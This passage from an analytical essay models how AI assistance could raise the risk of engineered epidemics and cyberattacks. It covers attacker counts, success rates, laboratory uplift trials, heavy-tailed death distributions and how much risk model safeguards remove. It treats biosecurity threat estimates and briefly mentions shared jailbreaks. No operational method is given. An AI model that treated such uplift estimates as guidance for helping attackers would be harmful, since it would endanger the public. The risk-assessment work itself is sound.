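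A more pessimistic scenario assumes AI also helps people find a virus that is likely to spread. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, and the yearly risk rises only from 1.05% to 1.3% (90% range 0.17% to 14.63%). But Righetti raises deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million, which brings the yearly death toll to 52,000 (range 4,000 to 985,000). On these figures, safeguards that blocked only this kind of help would prevent about three quarters of the deaths that AI adds, even if amateurs remained just as able to work in a laboratory.

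### Ability carries over from one step to the next

Multiplying two success rates assumes that people who pass one step are just as likely as anyone else to pass the next, which is usually false. Somebody careful and stubborn enough to master difficult laboratory work is probably also better than average at planning and keeping secrets.

Suppose 1,000 graduates include 100 who are unusually able. Of those 100, 50% would succeed in the laboratory and 60% would get past the operational obstacles. For the other 900, the figures are 1% and 10%. Across the whole group, the averages are 5.9% and 15%. About 31 people could do both, 30 of them from the able 100, but multiplying the two averages gives only about nine.

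Righetti tries to correct for this after several reviewers raised it. His comparisons suggest that about 20% of novices in general would succeed operationally, and he raises this to 50% for those who have succeeded in the laboratory. But his tables use 26%, which leaves out most of the correction. He also points out that the correction would be unnecessary if laboratory success were mostly luck, because the people who passed would then be no more capable than the rest.

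The same error can occur within a single factor. If a procedure has 14 hard steps and a 3% chance of a mistake at each, multiplying the steps' success rates gives a 65% chance of completing it. Righetti notes that this figure is too low if skill varies. A surgeon who has just completed ten operations without a mistake is probably skilled, and so more likely than average to get the eleventh right.

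AI could weaken the link between the steps. If a chatbot helps less skilled people complete the laboratory work, those who finish will be a less select group, and more of them will make operational mistakes. Righetti assumes, without data, that AI's help with planning roughly offsets this, so he keeps the operational factor the same in his AI scenario. If safeguards blocked the planning help but not the laboratory help, the factor should fall, and the scenario would overstate the danger.

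Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high. The model applies the success rate of all science graduates to the tiny number who would attempt mass murder, who may well be less competent than other graduates. Righetti cites research that finds many lone attackers are prone to blunders. In one study, by Hamm and Spaaij, 76% of lone attackers leaked something about their plans. Nobody knows whether this bias outweighs the one in the other direction.

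### Checking the estimates against other people's

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. One of the reviewers was Gary Ackerman, who co-wrote *Existential Terrorism*. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on the review, and paid the specialists $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. They gave a range for every factor, saw the result the model calculated from their answers, and could then replace it with their own final judgement.

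Across all eleven, the median chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year (90% range 0.01% to 1%), rising to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) in the main AI scenario. Median deaths rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). These figures are close to Righetti's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them.

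The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. For some factors, one reviewer's 90% range did not even overlap with another's. The six specialists thought that AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, a much smaller increase than Righetti's. Their median for deaths went from 5,000 to only 7,000. Subtracting one median from another is rough, but on their figures AI adds about 2,000 deaths a year and on his it adds 12,000. (Righetti's results also differ between versions. Righetti's abstract on the GovAI website gives 0.1% rising to 0.6% as his own conclusion, with about 10,000 expected deaths.)

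Researchers can ask people for the final probability instead of calculating it by multiplication. The 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters in Righetti's survey also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises their answers. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

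The median specialist said 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at solving problems with virology experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. In the second case, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, those measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but the estimate doesn't show how much of that reduction would come from the AI safeguards.

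The survey's 0.3% is not directly comparable with Righetti's 0.15%. The survey's figure covers only epidemics at least ten times larger than his minimum, but it isn't limited to lone attackers.

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the test, meeting one of the hypothetical conditions. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken at face value, the specialists' answers imply a yearly risk of 1.5% once that condition is met.

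A later panel disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before and after they learned the results of the Active Site laboratory trial. The panel's median risk estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. This covered any outbreak that people caused, by accident or on purpose, and that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The panels had different members, so the second may have been more sceptical. People may also react more strongly to an imagined AI breakthrough than to the same breakthrough once it has happened and the world looks much as before.

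The second panel also shows how badly experts can misjudge laboratory success, the factor that Righetti's AI scenario depends on. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. Specialists had therefore overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in the laboratory, although they had underestimated how soon it would do well on a virology test.

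After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded. They agreed with Righetti that risk would rise less than skill, but expected a wider gap than he does. They also expected slow progress, forecasting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. That forecast deserves little confidence, given the surprise over the virology test.

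### The same arithmetic for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each has four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars. Attempts are a separate factor because a criminal can attack many targets in a year, whereas Righetti's lone attacker spends months on one project. AI can therefore increase harm just by helping each attacker work faster.

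The researchers first estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, partly from records of past attacks. They then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these changes for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones, but they often predicted smaller increases in numbers of attackers, attempts and damage, and their estimates expressed less uncertainty. The results for those eight risk models therefore depend on simulated experts whose estimates probably tend to be low.

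In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time raised expected damage above the baseline. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Righetti's pattern may therefore not hold for other threats. In his scenario, AI raises expected harm mainly by helping amateurs succeed in the laboratory, because he chose a threat for which a lack of laboratory skill stops amateurs.

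The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability, unlike a number of attackers, can't exceed one. Righetti's estimates for biology show the same pattern. His range for biologists' chance of success in the laboratory is 5% to 50%, a factor of ten, while his range for how many biologists would try spans a factor of a hundred.

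### Is the precision spurious?

Sceptics can fairly object that multiplying six guesses produces another guess, however precise it looks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that a confident answer about AI and biological risk needs both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way to test it. It finds the existing studies immature, often speculative, or weak in method and transparency. Righetti's later model is unusually open about its assumptions, but it still has no test of its final estimate.

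Righetti discusses the objection himself. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, has pointed out that the past is little help in forecasting events as rare as bioterrorism. Experts using similar models can also reach vastly different conclusions, as Matthew Bunn and John Mueller did when each estimated the risk of nuclear terrorism. The uncertainty also grows with each multiplication. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

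The modellers reply that vague predictions are just as uncertain but hide the uncertainty. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is very hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly damage doesn't change, researchers can look for the mistake. Published numbers also let experts see which factor they disagree about. A developer that never estimates the risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether that is enough. Even so, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

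The reply is more convincing for cybercrime, which does measurable damage every year, than for epidemics. Ten years without an epidemic of this kind would do little to show which of Righetti's scenarios is right, because the chance of that happening is 90% under his AI scenario and more than 98% under his baseline.

His model is also better at comparing scenarios than at predicting deaths. If his rates of trying are all thirty times too high, as his appendix suggests for science graduates, expected deaths are thirty times too high both with and without AI, and AI still increases risk sevenfold. But a developer with a limit on added deaths needs the absolute figure. Under the illustrative limit of 1,000 a year, safeguards would have to remove 92% of the uplift if Righetti's estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year is right. With the lower rates, AI would add only 400 deaths a year, which is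 within the limit even without safeguards.

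## If one success is enough, does it matter that attackers are rare?

In discussing terrorists who want to destroy humanity, Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a maxim of the Irish Republican Army. The people the IRA tried to kill had to be lucky all the time, whereas "We only have to be lucky once." Applied to AI safeguards, the maxim seems to make the number of attackers irrelevant, because a single success could kill millions.

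The rarity of attackers matters because five hundred attempts are far more likely to include a success than a few. Unless attempts are so common that somebody is almost certain to succeed, halving the number of attackers roughly halves the risk, however deadly a success would be.

### The chance of at least one success

If N attempts each have an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

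*1 − (1 − p)^N*

The expected number of successes is Np. When Np is well below one, the chance of at least one success is almost equal to Np, because more than one success is very unlikely. The table shows this for attempts that each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding.

| Attempts | Expected successes (Np) | Chance of at least one success | Chance with half as many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
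| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 92% |

With 10 or 100 attempts, halving the number of attackers nearly halves the risk. With 5,000, someone will almost certainly succeed, and halving the number of attackers barely changes that. The maxim that one success is enough describes only the second case. Righetti's estimates for engineered epidemics are far from that case: 2.6 attempts a year, each with a 0.06% chance of success, give about 0.0016 expected successes a year.

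Even with 5,000 attempts, removing half the attackers would prevent half the successes. The chance of at least one success is the right measure only if the first success does all the damage, as it would if it caused human extinction. If a second epidemic would kill as many people as the first, expected harm keeps rising in proportion to the number of attempts.

The formula also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which would be false if attackers shared a jailbreak. Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt and each has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose instead that attackers can succeed only with a universal jailbreak, which circulates in one year out of 20 and gives each of them a 20% chance that year. The yearly chance of at least one success drops to 5%, but a year with a jailbreak averages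 about 20 successes. Expected harm is the same in both cases, so a developer that looked only at the chance of at least one success would wrongly conclude that the shared jailbreak had made the world safer.

### Small yearly risks add up

The same formula works for years instead of attempts. At Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, the chance of at least one engineered epidemic in 30 years is about 4%. At 1.05% a year, the rate in his main AI scenario, it is about 27%. Over a century, the chances are 14% and 65%.

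His 90% ranges for the yearly risk widen greatly over 30 years, to between 0.6% and 34% for the baseline and between 4% and 98% for the AI scenario. These figures also assume that the yearly risk stays constant, which is unlikely over decades in which vaccines, DNA screening and AI models will all change.

Adding up a small yearly risk over decades makes it easier to take seriously, but it doesn't justify a stricter yearly limit, because a limit of 1,000 added deaths a year already permits 30,000 over 30 years. Looking at the total does change how models compare. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it after a year, but an open-weight model adds risk for as long as people keep using their copies.

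### When the largest events dominate

The other reason to say one success is enough is that attacks could have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. The standard example is a power law, in which the probability of an event of size x is proportional to x^−α above some minimum size. The larger α is, the faster events become rare as their size increases. The probability of an event larger than x is proportional to x^−(α − 1), and some researchers report α − 1 instead of α.

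Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, imagine that human heights followed a power law with roughly the same average as now. About 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. The average would be almost useless for predicting any one person's height.

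*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review by the physicist Mark Newman, shows that if α is above 2, the mean is finite and equals (α − 1)/(α − 2) times the minimum size. The largest events, making up a fraction P of all events, then account for a share P^((α − 2)/(α − 1)) of the total. If α is 2 or less, the mean is infinite. Any real list of events still has an average, but it is a poor guide to the next list because eventually one event is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

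| Exponent α | Chance of exceeding a size ten times larger | Share of the total from the largest 1% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1/100 | 10% |
| 2.4 (terrorist attacks) | 1/25 | 27% |
| 2.1 | 1/13 | 66% |
| 1.71 (epidemics) | 1/5 | undefined, because the mean is infinite |

The labels for terrorism and epidemics come from the studies below. The small difference between 2.4 and 1.71 matters because a risk at 2.4 has a usable average, while the average at 1.71 depends on the worst event anyone is willing to consider.

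### The sizes of terrorist attacks

Clauset and colleagues found that deaths per attack follow a power law with an exponent of 2.38 among terrorist attacks since 1968 that killed at least 12 people. The deadliest attacks fit the same curve as the others, so they need no separate statistical explanation.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next largest, a truck bombing in Iraq. They removed the New York attack from the data and fitted curves to 10,000 random resamples of the rest, to allow for the small number of large attacks. When the fitted curve was a power law, each attack had about a one in 37,000 chance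 of being as deadly as New York. The at-least-one formula then gives about a 30% chance of such an attack among all 13,274.

Other curves gave lower estimates, though none made an attack on that scale very unlikely. A log-normal, whose tail eventually thins out faster than a power law's, gave 11%, and a stretched exponential gave 19%. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal in 2007, but Clauset and Woodard could not rule it out for the largest attacks.

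Their forecasts for the decade from 2012 show how much the number of attacks still matters when the tail is heavy.

| Deadly attacks a year worldwide | Ten-year chance of a 9/11-sized attack, power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 64% |

Raising the number of attacks from 400 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the chance. Another fivefold increase only doubles it under the power law, because the chance is already approaching 100%. Some evidence supports the assumption that the severity of attacks stays the same when their number changes. Between 1999 and 2006, the number of deadly attacks a year rose from 180 to 3,555, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%.

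A heavy tail can outweigh rarity. Attacks in which the attacker and target came from different countries make up only 12% of the database, but their tail is so heavy (an exponent of 1.93) that Clauset and Woodard estimate a 48% chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack among them. Chemical and biological attacks could also be very large, but Clauset and Woodard conclude that their rarity at every size outweighs their heavy tail. So for the weapons that most concern AI developers, the historical record supports the people who emphasise how few attackers there are.

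These estimates assume that every attack is an independent draw from one unchanging process. In an *Editorial* (2013) for the journal that published the paper, Susan Paddock of RAND notes that discussants questioned this assumption. One of the responses, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), also objects to predicting rare events from past events alone.

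The terrorism data are also a poor guide to attacks that kill millions. Extending the fitted power law far beyond the data gives a yearly chance of about 0.17% for an attack that kills 10,000 people, but less than one in a million for an attack that kills 2.5 million, which is Righetti's average for an engineered epidemic. Bombs and guns kill people near the attacker, whereas a virus can spread without further effort. Past epidemics are therefore a better guide to how bad the worst biological attacks could be.

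### The sizes of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and excludes those that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. It measures intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The chance of exceeding a given intensity fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.71, which corresponds to an α of 1.71. At that rate, an epidemic is still about a fifth as likely to exceed ten times a given intensity as to exceed the intensity itself.

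The number of outbreaks still matters. At the rate of recent outbreaks, Marani and colleagues expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 400 years. At the higher rate around 1918, they estimate once in 91 years, assuming the same distribution of intensities. They estimate that tripling today's rate would roughly triple the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic. The chance of at least one in a lifetime would rise by a smaller factor, because it grows more slowly as it gets large. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and other restrictions, the chance over a hundred years would go from 38% to 76%.

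Engineered viruses would cause additional outbreaks. If the sizes of those outbreaks followed the same curve as natural epidemics, doubling the number of attackers would still double the yearly risk from attacks at every level of severity.

This reasoning could fail if average deaths per epidemic were infinite, because expected harm would then be infinite whether there were one attacker a century or a thousand a year. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) also finds an extremely heavy tail in data from the past 2,500 years. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) concludes that nobody should base decisions about pandemic risk on an average or a single estimate without a real reason to treat the case as different.

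Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found the evidence inconclusive. A power law could fit, but so could distributions with thinner tails. Whichever curve is right, no epidemic can kill more people than are alive, and Cirillo and Taleb themselves describe the risk as "large yet finite". The mean death toll is therefore finite, so expected harm is again proportional to the number of attacks.

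The mean then depends heavily on the largest epidemics. Suppose, for illustration, that epidemic death tolls follow a power law with Marani and colleagues' exponent, between 10,000 and 8 billion deaths. The mean is about 1.2 million deaths. Only about one epidemic in 700 kills more than 100 million people, but those epidemics account for nearly three quarters of the mean. A record of 182 epidemics, the number for which Marani and colleagues had death tolls, would probably include none of them, so averaging that record would probably underestimate the danger badly.

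The averages Righetti compared show a similar dependence, falling to about a million deaths or fewer once he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million. Natural history may not be the right guide to those extreme cases. The forecasters in Righetti's survey, especially the specialists, thought people were far less likely to cause an epidemic of that size than the historical curve implies. He suggests that designing such a virus may be much harder than causing a smaller epidemic. But an attacker who wants mass death would avoid the mildest viruses.

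Including the extreme tail therefore changes expected harm by a factor of roughly three or four. That matters, but Righetti's ranges for how many people would attempt an attack span a factor of a hundred, so a developer could learn more from better evidence about attackers than from settling the dispute over power laws.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores an extreme version of the idea that one person could be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or a mixed blessing, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from ordinary materials.

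Bostrom's argument combines such a technology with three features of the present world. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing dangerous things in secret, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people have very different motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If destruction became easy enough, even a tiny residual would make disaster extremely likely unless the world changed at least one of those features. By disaster he means something like the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today.

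Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a similar warning from the astronomer Martin Rees, that if millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, one person's irrational act or mistake could kill everyone.

Both arguments are sound if destruction is that easy. In the formula, that means either p is close to one, so a few attackers are enough, or N is so large that Np is well above one. Righetti's AI scenario is very different. A 95% chance of an engineered epidemic within ten years would require a yearly chance of about 26%, roughly 25 times his estimate. The average epidemic in his scenario would also kill nearly 500 times fewer people than Bostrom's threshold requires.

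Kallenborn and Ackerman likewise judge it extremely unlikely, at least in the near to medium term, that terrorists could destroy humanity, because disease has natural limits and people can respond. But they also expect advances in biotechnology to keep reducing the skill that an attacker needs. Bostrom's hypothesis is most useful as a warning about where that trend could lead. Developers have reason to watch how easy an attack has become, because the case for tolerating a few determined attackers weakens as p rises.

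### The sceptics

John Mueller, a political scientist who argues that governments exaggerate the threat of terrorism, mainly emphasizes how hard the worst attacks are to carry out. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he lists about twenty obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome to build and use a nuclear bomb. If they had a 50% chance at each, they would succeed about once in a million attempts. Even if a hundred groups tried, the chance that any of them would succeed would be only about one in 10,000.

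The conclusion depends heavily on the 50% figure. If the chance of passing each obstacle were 80%, the chance of passing all twenty would be more than 1%, about 12,000 times higher. A technology that helps a little at every step could therefore make a hopeless plan merely difficult. The calculation also leaves out how ability carries over from one obstacle to the next.

Mueller also compares terrorism with everyday dangers such as drowning in a bathtub. Cirillo and Taleb reject such comparisons for contagious disease. Deaths from falls or car accidents barely change from year to year because one accident rarely leads to another, whereas infections multiply. A century of records would therefore give a good estimate of next year's bathtub deaths, but a century without a pandemic would be much weaker evidence about the risk of one. Their objection is weaker for ordinary terrorism, which kills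 far fewer people than pandemics do, although a single day in 2001 accounts for most American deaths from terrorism in recent decades.

Rees predicted in the early 2000s that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. In 2017, the psychologist Steven Pinker made a public bet with him that it would not. Pinker argues that few people have both the desire and the competence to cause such a disaster, and that ambitious plots usually need accomplices, who may fail or turn back. No known terrorist attack came close to meeting the terms. COVID-19 complicated the result because it would count as an accident if it came from a laboratory, and its origin was still disputed when the deadline passed.

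The bet is poor evidence about AI-enabled attacks. It covered accidents as well as terrorism, and even if the risk had been 1.05% a year, there was an 83% chance of no such event in 18 years. Pinker could therefore have been right to expect none and still have underestimated a risk that safeguards ought to reduce.

### Severity, irreversibility and zero risk

People who say that one success is enough may mean that an attack could be extremely severe, that irreversible losses deserve extra weight, or that no level of risk is acceptable. Heavy tails directly support only the claim about severity.

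Under the illustrative power law for epidemics, the median epidemic kills about 27,000 people, but the average death toll is 1.2 million. A developer that planned for the median would underestimate expected harm by a factor of about 44. An average this high can justify strong safeguards even when attackers are rare, because each successful attack is expected to kill so many people. Expected harm still rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

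Giving irreversible losses extra weight requires a fact and a value judgement that no distribution can supply. The fact is that some attacks could cause a loss from which humanity would never recover, although most epidemics, including terrible ones, would not. The judgement is how much worse such a loss is than the deaths themselves. Suppose one engineered epidemic in 10,000 killed everyone alive. Counting only those 8 billion deaths would add 800,000 to the average death toll per epidemic, less than a third of Righetti's 2.5 million. Someone who also counted the future generations who would never exist might multiply the 800,000 by a hundred or more, and extinction would then account for most of the total. But with thirty times fewer attackers, even this larger total would be thirty times smaller.

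The claim that no level of risk is acceptable requires the further premise that no benefit can justify any added chance of catastrophe. Few people apply that premise consistently. It would rule out biology degrees and DNA synthesis as well as AI models, and it would imply that a one in ten chance of disaster is no worse than one in a billion.

A strict limit on the chance of extreme events expresses the same concern in a more workable way, and a developer could use it alongside a limit on expected deaths. For example, the limit might allow AI to add at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Righetti's main scenario adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic of any size. Under the illustrative power law, the added yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million is about 1 in 77,000, so safeguards would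 have to remove about a quarter of the added risk. If attackers were thirty times rarer, the model would meet the limit without any safeguards. If the limit were a hundred times stricter, safeguards would have to remove about 99% of the added risk at Righetti's rates, and about 77% if attackers were thirty times rarer.

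## Which level of attacker skill must safeguards stop?

A safeguard that stops an amateur may not stop a trained virologist, so a developer needs to know which poses the greater risk. On Righetti's figures, trained biologists account for most of the risk of an engineered epidemic without AI, but science graduates account for most of it once a capable model is available. This reversal depends on the assumption that AI makes graduates about eleven times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and the best trial so far found a much smaller effect.

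### From lone amateurs to state programmes

Righetti sorts potential attackers into five tiers by training and money.

| Tier | Training and facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals (one to five people) | At most an undergraduate degree, a basic home set-up | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals (one to five people) | Relevant doctorates, perhaps access to a university laboratory | $10,000 to $1 million |
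| Somewhat capable groups | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates, a moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable groups | More than tens of such people, purpose-built facilities, plausibly state links | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable groups | A world-class team with state-of-the-art facilities, probably state links | $100 million to $10 billion |

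Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, adjusted for inflation, which puts it among the somewhat capable groups. South Africa and Iraq spent roughly $30 million and $80 million on their biological weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union about $35 billion. Despite its spending, Aum failed several times to make biological agents before it turned to sarin.

A skilled individual may have better odds of success than a less skilled group. The experts in Rose and colleagues' 2024 report gave highly skilled individuals a 55 to 75% chance of success, compared with 40 to 50% for somewhat capable groups. This may be partly because individuals can keep their plans secret for longer. In an American study that Righetti cites, lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for groups.

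Righetti excludes the larger groups from his model partly because AI can add less to the chances of people who could already succeed. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, concluded in 2016 that states often had the ability to engineer the viruses it studied. A chatbot's safeguards also offer little protection against states, which can build their own models or steal someone else's.

Organised groups without state backing are a harder case. In 1993, the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an airborne anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti thinks producing enough anthrax for this is beyond lone attackers but plausibly within reach of a moderately resourced group. A developer that plans only for lone amateurs would therefore overlook an attack that could be as deadly as his average epidemic.

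The boundaries between tiers depend partly on the analyst's choices. The biologist Kevin Esvelt counts only people likely to have the necessary skills already, and estimates that the US gains a little over 500 new specialists a year, about a fifth of Righetti's figure. A determined and resourceful graduate may also be more dangerous than a half-hearted biologist, and Righetti points out that he could have sorted people by wealth or by how good they are at getting things done.

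### Many amateurs, few specialists

There are about 133 science graduates for every biologist with a laboratory doctorate. By Righetti's point estimates for a world without AI, a biologist is about 515 times as likely as a graduate to make and release a virus in a given year, because biologists both try and succeed more often. Since 515 is larger than 133, biologists account for more of the total risk. In his main AI scenario, that ratio falls to 47, so graduates account for more.

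The table below divides the risk by tier, which Righetti doesn't do. Its figures are products of his point estimates, so its totals are about twice his simulated medians.

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the people in the model | 0.07% | 9% | 91% |
| Expected deaths a year without AI | 3,000 (74%) | 800 (19%) | 300 (6%) |
| Expected deaths a year in the AI scenario | 6,000 (21%) | 17,200 (60%) | 5,200 (18%) |
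| Deaths that AI adds | 3,000 (12%) | 16,400 (67%) | 4,900 (20%) |

Safeguards that returned science graduates and the "others" to their baseline, but did not hinder biologists, would remove about 88% of the added deaths. About 3,000 added deaths a year would remain, three times the illustrative limit of 1,000 used earlier. To meet that limit, a developer would have to remove everything the model adds to the chances of both of those groups, and two thirds of what it adds to biologists' chances. If attackers of every kind were thirty times rarer, biologists would add only 100 deaths a year, and the developer could meet the limit without hindering them.

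The 88% figure is fragile because it depends on Righetti's assumption that AI would double biologists' success rate in the laboratory, from 20% to 40%. Righetti estimated this indirect effect by judgement rather than measuring it. The next table varies this assumption and several others.

| Change to Righetti's main AI scenario | Deaths added through biologists | Deaths added through everyone else | Share removed by stopping only non-biologists |
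|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 21,300 | 88% |
| AI raises biologists' laboratory success to 80% | 9,000 | 21,300 | 70% |
| AI raises it to 80% and biologists also try twice as often | 21,100 | 21,300 | 50% |
| AI helps biologists, and only them, to find a deadlier virus | 33,200 | 21,300 | 39% |
| Non-biologists try thirty times less often | 3,000 | 700 | 19% |
| AI multiplies non-biologists' laboratory success by only 1.4, and they try no more often than before | 3,000 | 400 | 12% |

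The case with a deadlier virus uses two values from Righetti's more pessimistic scenario, a 30% chance of an epidemic and 10 million deaths if there is one, which he applies to every tier. Many of the experts he interviewed thought it unlikely that an individual, particularly a non-expert, would discover a new pandemic virus, so it is reasonable to consider a case where AI gives only the specialists that ability. His reviewers also thought the chance that a release causes an epidemic would differ between tiers.

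The lower guess in Righetti's appendix implies roughly thirty times fewer attempts by non-biologists. That would make biologists the main concern even if AI helped graduates as much as he assumes. So a developer can't tell from tests of the model alone which tier to worry about. It also needs to know how much more often trained people attempt attacks.

Science graduates could become much more dangerous if AI made an attack look both feasible and attractive. Righetti finds that total deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if only their laboratory success rate rose to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rose to one per million. If both rose, the total would exceed 100,000.

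### What trials show about uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the Active Site laboratory trial, the largest public test of whether AI helps novices do this kind of work. Righetti is one of the paper's senior authors. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use.

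The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the trial's five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

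So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before failing, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

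Righetti's scenario depends on an elevenfold increase for science graduates, far above the top of that interval. If 1.4 is closer to the truth and AI still doubles biologists' success, stopping everyone except biologists would prevent only 12% of the added deaths (last row of the table). If AI multiplied every tier's chances by the same factor, biologists would account for 74% of the added risk, the same share as without AI.

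But the models in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, couldn't study between sessions, and often used the models poorly. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people attempt tasks separately rather than as one project. The 6.6% success rate without AI therefore doesn't contradict Righetti's estimate that only 1% of science graduates could make influenza.

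Novices do much better with AI when the work stays on a computer. Zhang (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so many novices were not using the models' full abilities.

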